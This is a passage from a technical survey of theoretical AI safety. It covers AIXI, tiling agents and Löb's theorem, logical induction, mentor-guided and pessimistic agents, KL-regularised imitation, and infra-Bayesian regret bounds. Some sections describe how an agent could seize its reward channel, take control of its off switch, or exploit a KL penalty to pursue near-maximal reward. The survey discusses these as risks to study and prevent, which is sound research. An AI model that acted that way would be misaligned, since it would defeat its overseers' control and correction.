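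Some may object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal computer behind it is unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to require that the chosen computer and some standard one can each run the other's programs after a short translation. The dogmatic computer can meet this requirement when π is a simple policy, such as doing nothing. With ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard computer's programs, and the number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends on the complexity of π. The requirement also leaves open which computer should be the standard.

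Extra exploration removes the dependence on U. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance in every computable environment approaches the best possible from its current situation. To do this, it takes actions that by its own calculations are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy earns little there.

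### An agent outside its world

AIXI is uncomputable, like its predictor, so no environment in its hypothesis class can contain AIXI itself. If AIXI were part of the world it models, its learning problem would be nonrealizable.

The formula also assumes that AIXI will make every later choice, whatever happens to the machine it runs on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not in the game. A real AI system runs on hardware that its own actions can affect, so a theory of such systems has to treat the agent as part of its environment.

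An obvious fix is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then chooses actions by expected reward. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no existing proof, so they tried to construct one. They used a simple test environment in which the agent outputs a bit and receives that bit as its reward. They showed that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes reliably sure of this rule, although the mixture in ordinary AIXI learns it. Joint AIXI's predictor fails because it has to account for the actions as well, and no program can generate these sequences.

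This result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever pick them itself, so the result does not prove that Joint AIXI fails. They also found that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 restores learning in every deterministic environment, but whether it does so in random environments remains open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to a different weakness. Joint AIXI is probably so hard to compute that its own hypothesis class is not guaranteed to contain its interaction with the environment, so the repair does not make the problem realizable.

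Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version that MIRI researchers built on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. An agent with access to one can belong to its own hypothesis class. An algorithm can approximate such an oracle more closely the longer it runs. But the agent still needs unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would evaluate a chance to improve its own reasoning.

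### Trusting a successor

If an AI system can rewrite itself or build a more capable system, a proof that it is benign is worth little unless the proof carries over to its successor. MIRI's researchers studied this problem with "tiling" agents, which approve successors similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T that includes arithmetic, and acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule on a faster computer. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, since the successor is useful precisely because it will find actions that its parent could not. The parent needs a general argument:

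1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves about the safety of an action is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The second step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write Prov(φ) for the statement that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, such that T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ). If T proves ψ, then it also proves Prov(ψ) → φ. T also proves Prov(ψ), because checking a given proof is mechanical, and the two together yield φ. The same reasoning works within T, so T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ). Suppose that T also proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then T proves Prov(ψ) → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, hence also Prov(ψ), and hence φ.

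Let φ be "action b is safe". The parent can justify the second step for b only if T already proves that b is safe. The parent would therefore have to find a separate safety proof for every action the successor might take, which would waste the faster computer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and described ways around it, each with a drawback. In one, the successor reasons in a weaker system than its parent. If the parent's system contains T plus the axiom Prov(φ) → φ for every φ, the parent can approve a successor that reasons in T. That successor can approve only agents with a system weaker than T, and so on. A parent that starts n levels up can therefore have at most n successive descendants, each able to prove less than the one before.

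In another construction, the parent and successor share a system that contains an unspecified whole number κ, which falls by one each time a parent trusts its successor. The agents no longer get weaker, but the parent's guarantee covers only a finite, unspecified number of steps instead of the unlimited future.

Under these methods, trust still requires proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because such an agent could be 99% sure that T is reliable without having proved it. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve similar successors, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

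### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory offers little help to an agent that is unsure about mathematics. Its rules require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any calculation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues worked out what a reasoner with limited time could do instead.

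Their reasoner gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily, while a slow process publishes theorems. They treat the probabilities as market prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are programs that compute how much to buy or sell from all prices to date. Each trader's computing time may grow from day to day, but no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

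A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where "possible" means under some assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever after that. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

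Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. List all the permitted traders, and make versions of each with every possible budget, so that no version can lose more than its budget.
2. Combine them into a single trading firm, in which the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b). If any trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
3. On each day n, search for prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

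The firm gains at most $1 in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), so it cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader.

Suitable prices exist only because traders must respond smoothly to small price changes. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other, no price would be stable. But a trader that shifts smoothly from buying to selling does neither at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends this to many sentences at once. If such a sentence appears every day, its price approaches 50 cents.

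The useful properties all follow from one argument. If a permitted trader could detect a pattern not reflected in the prices, it could use the pattern to make unlimited money, so the prices must come to reflect it. For example, suppose a fast program lists theorems, one a day, whose proofs are extremely long. The price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1, although its proof may not appear for centuries. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.

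If the system T that supplies a logical inductor's theorems is consistent, the inductor's probability that T has no proof of a contradiction below a given length also approaches 1, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. T cannot prove that it has no contradiction at any length, and the inductor's probability for that claim stays below 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors have a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out a similar kind of self-trust for the agent that relies on proofs. However, the result covers the reasoner's own future beliefs and not a successor's actions, and it holds only approximately and in the long run.

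The guarantees are asymptotic by design. A trader that makes a billion dollars and then stops does not count as exploiting the market, because its gains are bounded. A logical inductor would also remain one if any finite run of its prices were replaced with nonsense.

One also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is still outside a margin after the day named for that margin. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide this for every sentence of a system that includes arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical,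 and it does not choose actions.

### What this means for benign behaviour

None of these theorems shows that an agent is benign, even in a narrow formal sense. Solomonoff's bound and logical induction are about accurate beliefs, which are as useful to a harmful agent as to a benign one. AIXI pursues reward, so Soares and Fallenstein's warning about agents seizing their reward channels applies to it.

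In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. This does not favour AIXI over other policies, because Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. Given any policy and a rival that does better in some environment, they construct a computable environment that responds identically to both until a point where they act differently. From then on, it gives maximum reward to an agent that acted as the first policy does at that point and no reward to one that acted as the rival does, so the rival does worse in this environment.

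Hutter's proof was correct, but the property he proved was too weak to distinguish AIXI from an idle machine. A proposed definition of benign behaviour needs to be tested in the same way, by looking for obviously harmful policies that satisfy it.

The negative results are more directly useful because they rule out specific shortcuts. A proof that a Bayesian agent is benign has to restrict the prior, and an agent that modifies itself cannot rely on a proof within its own formal system that the system is sound. These results don't settle whether today's AI systems would fail in the same ways, because a trained neural network has no explicit prior over programs and acts without first finding a proof.

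## Can an agent learn without making irreversible mistakes?

Most learning algorithms learn what an action does by trying it. This works when a mistake only reduces reward slightly, but not when one mistake does permanent harm. Kosoy and, separately, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have designed agents that avoid such mistakes by letting a mentor (a trusted human or policy) choose some of their actions.

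### Regret bounds and traps

A regret bound is a theorem that limits the regret of a learner π, whichever environment μ in its hypothesis class is the true one:

Regret(π, μ) ≤ f(T) for every μ in H

Here T is the number of steps. The bound is useful if f grows more slowly than T, because the loss per step then shrinks towards zero. For example, if f(T) = 10√T and each reward is between 0 and 1, the bound after 100 steps is 100, which is already the most the agent could lose. After a million steps it is 10,000, or 1% of the maximum total reward.

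Learners with such bounds usually try every promising action often enough to find out how good it is, which is dangerous in an environment with traps. By Kosoy's definition, once an agent is in a trap, its regret grows in proportion to T whatever it does next.

In one of her examples, only the agent's first action affects its rewards. In environment 1, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step, and action B leads to a reward of +1. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. If the agent picks A with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is 2pT in environment 1 and 2(1 − p)T in environment 2. These add up to 2T, so the regret is at least T in one of the two environments. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after choosing.

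Standard bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing the agent's life into episodes. The environment may reset after each episode, or the theorist may compare the agent only with the best policy from whatever state it has already reached. In the second case, a trap counts against the agent only in the episode when it enters, because later comparisons start from the damaged state. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for these standards explore at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery or on an expensive spacecraft, unless a simulator is accurate enough to train in. Other people can also make an environment irreversible, because they remember what the agent did to them.

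The two-environment example is an extreme case because nothing the agent can safely observe distinguishes the environments. People can predict that a nuclear war would be a disaster without fighting one, because they have theories that connect it to things they have seen. An agent could do the same if its hypotheses included such connections. But a very broad hypothesis class also contains hypotheses in which the connection fails, and a guarantee for the whole class has to cover those too.

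Learning can be slow even without traps. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal with a password. The agent types one bit per step. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one leads to a state where it can stay and collect a reward of 1 per step. If the password is 20 bits long, there are 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) possibilities, so an agent that tries them in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than 10 million key presses.

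Yet this environment is simple by the usual measures. Its description is a few lines plus the 20 bits, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps. Learning time cannot be bounded by a fixed power of the description length and the number of steps, because each extra bit of password doubles the time. Kosoy would prefer to treat the password as random and measure regret only for information with some structure to learn. In 2023 she listed a bound of that kind among her open problems.

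### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy argues that for any task people can do, someone already knows enough to avoid the traps. This knowledge is hard to put into the algorithm because much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down. Her agent can therefore delegate an action to an advisor, then observe what the advisor did and what happened next.

The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long term. Since ε can be small, the advisor may be quite bad at the task. For example, someone who pulls levers at random would qualify if no lever does lasting damage. The agent therefore could not achieve low regret by delegating every time, and has to learn to do better than its advisor.

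The algorithm has a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. It works as follows:

1. Give all the hypotheses equal weight.
2. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and adopt the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, check the other hypotheses on the list. If the advisor would never take this action in the current state according to any one of them, delegate.
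4. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, and remove any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If step 4 removes the hypothesis the agent is following, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis. It delegates when no such action exists.

In the two-environment example, the agent starts with weights of ½ and ½. If it draws environment 2, where A is the best action, it delegates, because in environment 1 the advisor would never take A. If the advisor then takes B, the weight of environment 2 drops to zero, and the agent never needs to delegate again.

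The general proof works the same way. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so on average it learns something each time. Its initial uncertainty is ln N and it gains information of at least order ηε per delegation, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). The argument resembles the one for the majority-vote learner, where each mistake removes at least half of the list.

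The agent removes unlikely hypotheses because even one with a weight of one in a billion could otherwise force it to keep delegating. It may discard the true hypothesis this way, but the probability of this is at most about ηN, averaged over the hypotheses.

Kosoy's agent discounts later rewards, and the discount rate determines roughly how many steps ahead it plans. If it plans about T steps ahead, the theorem limits total regret to the order of T^(3/4) and the number of delegations to the order of T^(1/4). When T grows 16-fold, the bound on regret per step halves and the bound on delegations doubles.

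This bound holds for finite time, unlike the asymptotic results about AIXI and logical induction, but its constants are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor picks a best action with probability 10%, and a recoverable mistake loses about one unit of reward. Even if an unspecified constant in the theorem equals 1, the bound is below the maximum possible regret only when the agent plans more than about 55 million steps ahead. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem does not prove this. The designer must also choose T in advance, because the threshold and the length of the intervals depend on it.

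### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a far larger hypothesis class, which can include every computable environment. Their agent plans for the worst case among the models it takes seriously. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by their current weight, and take them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β.
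2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. Select the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random by weight, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world. Defer to the mentor if the result beats the worst case from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst case is zero.

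A simplified example has two models. Model A has a weight of 0.995 and predicts that a bold action pays 1. Model B has a weight of 0.005 and predicts that it pays −100. The agent can take the bold action or hand over to a mentor, whose safe action pays 0.3. An ordinary Bayesian agent expects

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) = 0.495

from the bold action, which is more than 0.3, so it acts. A pessimist with β = 0.999 cannot stop at model A, which covers only 99.5% of the weight. It has to include model B, so its worst case is −100 and it defers. In the full design all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If −100 becomes 0 on that scale, the rule about a worst case of zero makes the agent defer every time.

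The choice of β is crucial, because with β = 0.99, model A is enough by itself and the agent acts boldly. Evidence can have the same effect. If the agent watches the mentor and sees events that are ten times as likely under A as under B, the weight of B falls to about 0.0005, and even the agent with β = 0.999 ignores it. The agent then accepts a chance of about one in 2,000 of losing 100.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models. The first two are that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The third result is about safety and covers the agent's whole life. For any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E if β is close enough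 to 1. The designers don't need to be able to define E, as long as they know that a program within the computing limits of the agent's world-models could recognise it.

The proof uses an imaginary environment much like the one that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ′ be a copy that behaves identically until E happens and pays nothing for ever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, the two make the same predictions, so no data can change their relative weights. If μ′ is among the models that the agent takes seriously, the worst case for any action that causes E is zero. The agent then either prefers another action or defers. The weights of μ and μ′ may fall through bad luck, but the probability that they ever fall to 1/c of their starting values is at most 1/c. It follows that

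probability that the agent causes E first ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ′)

where w(μ′) is the weight of the copy at the start.

Suppose that the prior favours short programs and that describing the catastrophe adds 20 bits to the program for μ. The copy then has about a millionth of μ's weight. Even if the agent has watched the mentor long enough for μ's weight to be close to 1, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. An agent this pessimistic has to consider a great many strange models, and for almost any action, at least one of them is likely to predict a terrible outcome. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) said it was unclear how useful the agent would be once people could be confident of its safety. Shah raised the same doubt in a comment, although he thought people underrated the idea that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough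 to prevent a catastrophe.

A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of ½. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that it would outperform people, since people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

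They also suggest informally that pessimism might stop an agent from seizing its reward channel. Suppose someone enters the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The data fit two models equally well, one in which the reward is whatever the keyboard sends and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to take over the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from a takeover, because it would make the operators unhappy.

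### Relying on a mentor

Both designs depend on what the mentor does. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe once it is sure enough that the advisor might take it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written about her programme, gives the example of an AI that sees a person survive Russian roulette and might then sign that person up for many more games. Kosoy's theorem rules this out by assuming that the advisor never risks a trap, but real people do. If an advisor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each time the agent delegates to it, then 1,000 delegations carry a risk of about 10%, even before the agent copies any of the advisor's actions.

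Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not require a perfect mentor. But the mentor could still cause the catastrophe E, and the guarantee would then no longer cover E because it would have a precedent. They make a good case for a mentor who acts over one who watches and intervenes. A supervisor may fail to recognise a long and complicated series of actions that ends in disaster, but the same person would be very unlikely to carry out such a series unprompted.

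Byrnes also notes that the AI and the human need the same set of actions. This is easy to arrange if they share a keyboard, but much harder if a robot and a person cook together, since their arms differ and they move at the same time.

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a scheme that allows the user to make irreversible mistakes. It aims to ensure that, by the user's own beliefs, the AI doesn't make things worse than leaving her to work alone. The user regularly reports how likely she is to succeed or fail within the next hour, day and so on. In an example from Byrnes, she has at most a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the next hour. The AI draws five samples of what she might do in that hour and carries out the one with the best prospects. Each sample has at most a 1% chance of leading to such a mistake, so the chosen one has at most a 5% chance. The AI takes over only when it calculates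 that the gain from using the best of five plans outweighs the extra risk.

The human may now enter traps, but her estimates of her own chances have to be accurate. Kosoy described this as her usual method, which is to solve the problem under generous assumptions and then weaken them one at a time.

Byrnes mainly objects that the AI learns from what people do, not how they think. He argues that the AI can judge a new idea better than its user only if it has already had the idea. He believes this requires a search in which the AI learns which lines of thought are worth pursuing. During this search, the AI could discover that controlling its off switch would help it learn more, and a rule about what it may type does not govern what happens while it thinks. Kosoy agreed that the AI would have to learn how to reason and said she was trying to formalise this, but she did not think it invalidated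 her approach.

The theorems cannot settle this dispute, because they assume that thinking takes no time and has no side effects. In both designs, the agent affects the world only through its official actions.

### A true model and enough computation

Both sets of theorems also require that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Kosoy's class is a finite list of environments, each with finitely many states. Cohen and Hutter's can include every computable environment, which makes the assumption much easier to accept. But an agent that can actually run has to use a smaller class, and if the true environment is missing from it, the agent may become almost certain of a model that leaves out the danger. The pessimistic agent's class would also lack μ′, which the safety proof depends on.

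Planning around traps is computationally difficult for any agent. Kosoy notes that the best Bayesian plan is NP-hard to compute even with a few simple, deterministic hypotheses, so no known method is fast in every case. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is intractable except with very simple model classes, and hope that approximations will keep its good properties. Cohen has suggested training an adversary to look for simple models that fit past observations but predict that the agent's current plan will turn out badly. In his doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) argues that pessimism is a viable path to safe agents if they can measure their own uncertainty well. The thesis includes a new type of Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a margin of error with each prediction. This new type outperformed comparably fast methods on standard tests.

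### Staying close to an imitation of humans

Companies that train chatbots use a cheaper method to keep an agent near trusted behaviour. They first train a network to predict what people write, and then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from the original predictor. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent π and a predictor b, measured in bits, it is

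KL(π‖b) = Σₐ π(a) log₂ [π(a) / b(a)]

If the predictor gives an action a probability of one in a million and the agent always takes it, the penalty is about 20 bits. Taking an action that the predictor gives zero probability makes the penalty infinite.

The weakness is that the predictor only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose they would never take a certain action, but the predictor is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The predictor is still a good imitation, since the divergence of the people from it is only about 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it takes that action 1% of the time and they never do.

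Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this gives an agent a great deal of freedom in new situations. They assume that the predictor is an ideal Bayesian imitator with Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a simple event E that has not happened yet.
2. For every hypothesis about how people act, there is another that agrees with it until E happens and then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward. Its program is longer by some number of bits Δ, which is small if E and the reward are simple to describe.
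3. The two hypotheses fit all the data so far equally well, so the second still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Once E happens, an agent can therefore pursue near-maximal reward for a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 30 and the agent takes a million further actions, the penalty averages 0.00003 bits per action, so only a very strict limit would stop the agent. The result matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward.

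More data from well-behaved people barely helps. Some simple events will have occurred in the extra data, so E has to be more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training sets. Some other measures of distance are worse. A 1% limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, would allow an agent to follow a catastrophic plan 1% of the time even if the imitation were perfect.

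A trained network is not an ideal Bayesian, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the predictor. They found that Mixtral did not rule out simple behaviours and that an agent trained to stay close to it exploited this. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, and they considered the systems of the time too weak to fail exactly as the theorem describes. The experiment did not test whether policies that earn near-maximal reward are simple, the condition that keeps Δ small.

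They propose replacing the predictor with an imitator that asks a human for help when it is unsure what the human would do. In theory this avoids the problem, because the imitator no longer has to assign probability to actions that a person might never take. The exact version is as intractable as ideal Bayesian imitation, so they could not test it.

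## What can be guaranteed when the agent's models are all wrong?

The theorems about mentors require the agent's hypothesis class to contain the true environment, which it never does for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the world would have an astronomically large number of states, and that physics involves far more computation than any agent inside it can do. The agent can't solve this by considering every possible environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* traces this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no method learns well in every environment.

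Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H, such as all programs that choose a move within a second. A strategy that does well against everything in H may have to simulate many of these programs, which takes longer than a second, so it is not in H. If both players use such strategies, both face a nonrealizable problem. Finding a natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain-of-truth problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes it as still open, despite some progress with reflective oracles. That progress requires all the agents to use the same oracle, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

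### Low regret on the wrong hypotheses

An agent can do well in a wide range of environments and still not behave sensibly in others. David Matolcsi, who studied Kosoy's theory on a research scholarship, gives an example. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the latest action and on chance. The agent plays Y as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first exception, it plays X forever.

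If the observations are fair coin tosses, the expected total loss is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and no bandit raises it above about 2.2. The agent therefore has very low regret under all its hypotheses. But if the observations alternate forever, as a record of day and night would, the agent's total loss after a million steps is a million.

The problem remains with a broader class of hypotheses. Hypotheses with finitely many hidden states can describe day and night, but an agent could wait for a more complicated pattern that none of them predicts. Matolcsi found such policies contrived, and training might never produce one, but a proof that relies only on low regret does not rule them out.

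Choosing the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret helps in some cases. If the agent assumes that its actions don't affect its observations, and gives every finite sequence of observations positive probability, this policy never plays Y, because replacing Y with X can only help. But the policy is usually intractable to compute.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to obtain guarantees in such cases. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes it as a way to analyse reinforcement learning when one cannot assume that the environment is in the hypothesis class. The central idea is that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Instead of a single probability distribution over outcomes, it gives a set K of distributions, any of which might be right. The agent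 chooses the action a with the best worst case:

maximise over a: the minimum over P in K of E_P[r(a, outcome)]

Here E_P is the expected value under P, and r is the reward.

Suppose a bet on heads costs 0.45 and pays 1. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 expects to gain 0.05, so it accepts. An agent that knows only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 judges the bet by the worst case, 0.4. It would then lose 0.05 on average, so it declines.

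It also declines a bet on tails at the same price. No agent with a single probability would decline both, because either heads or tails must have a probability of at least 0.5. But the cautious agent would buy the two bets together, since they cost 0.90 and pay 1 for certain. It would also buy one of them chosen by tossing its own fair coin. The chosen bet wins half the time whatever the true probability of heads is, so the expected gain is 0.05. For such an agent, a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed one, which is never true for a Bayesian.

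People behave similarly in an experiment known as the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Subjects usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows that a range of probabilities explains this. If the probability of drawing each colour from the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, either bet on that urn has a worst-case expected value of $40, while a bet on the first has an expected value of $50.

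The theory requires K to be convex, so if it contains two distributions, it must also contain every mixture of them. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the agent's choice, because the expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts. Updating on evidence is harder than in the ordinary theory, because applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in K can make the agent abandon a plan it rightly preferred at the start. The full theory therefore replaces K with a more general object.

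Kosoy illustrates open hypotheses with an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. On any day, residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the total and allows every possible split. One of them can be true even if the split follows rules too complicated for the algorithm to represent. The algorithm has to learn the total and find settings that keep waiting times low for the worst possible split.

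At least one model must therefore still be true, but it can be much vaguer than a complete description of the world. In the example with day and night, the hypothesis "anything may happen" is true. The best policy under this hypothesis is to always play X, so an agent with low regret under it can play Y only rarely.

### Regret against a worst case

At the start of the learning problem, nature fixes a true hypothesis h, which the agent does not know. In each of T rounds:

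1. The agent chooses an action x.
2. Nature chooses any distribution in the set h(x). It may take the whole history into account and may be hostile.
3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives the reward.

Let V be the best expected reward per round that an agent who knew h could guarantee. The regret is

R = T·V − the agent's expected total reward

This is a weaker standard than ordinary regret, because it compares the agent with what h guarantees rather than with the best policy for what nature does. The regret can be negative if nature's choices let the agent earn more than h guarantees. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that low regret under all of them means doing about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. If "at least 0.3 per round" and "at least 0.6 per round" are both true and achievable, the agent has to average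 nearly 0.6.

Kosoy proved the first bounds for a broad class of such bandits, in which linear equations determine the possible distributions for each action. The expected regret is at most

Õ(Z²(1/s + 1)R₀√(WT))

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, W is the number of dimensions of the space in which the equations take their values, and R₀ measures how sensitive the equations are to small changes. The quantity s depends on the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of all distributions. If they barely graze it, s is close to zero and the bound is large, because a small error can then change which outcomes seem possible. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes.

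Appel and Kosoy reduced Z² to Z and developed a general theory of which problems an agent can learn. The theory depends on how much reward an agent might lose under hypotheses that its own actions would barely distinguish from its current beliefs. Let ε measure how easily its actions would distinguish the two. If the possible loss shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of ε, and the agent can form good enough estimates, its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't always match. When the loss shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2), before accounting for estimation error.

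The estimates come from a prediction market, much as in logical induction. Each of N hypotheses has a bettor, who bets whenever the market's odds conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to profit whenever the odds are wrong, but that bettor's wealth cannot exceed the total. The total error relative to a true hypothesis, in a standard measure of distance between distributions, is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With 1,024 hypotheses and 99% confidence, this bound is about 12, however long the agent runs.

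Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose the true hypothesis implies a reward of at least 0.7, the market forecasts 0.9, and the actual reward is 0.8. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so only this bettor can correct it.

Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning in episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, regret over T episodes is at most Õ(H√(S³AT)), if total rewards are suitably bounded. An earlier bound by other researchers grew faster, as T^(2/3). Neither the bandit setting nor the episodic one contains traps, since a bandit has no lasting state and each episode starts afresh.

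### Algorithms that can run

Neither of Appel and Kosoy's bounds comes with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a special case, in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball and the average outcome y of an action x satisfies unknown linear equations. Their simpler version works in blocks of n rounds:

1. Keep an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes known to be possible so far.
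2. Choose the action whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. If some action has no outcome inside it, try that action instead.
3. Repeat the action n times and average the outcomes. This reduces the random error to about 1/√n.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

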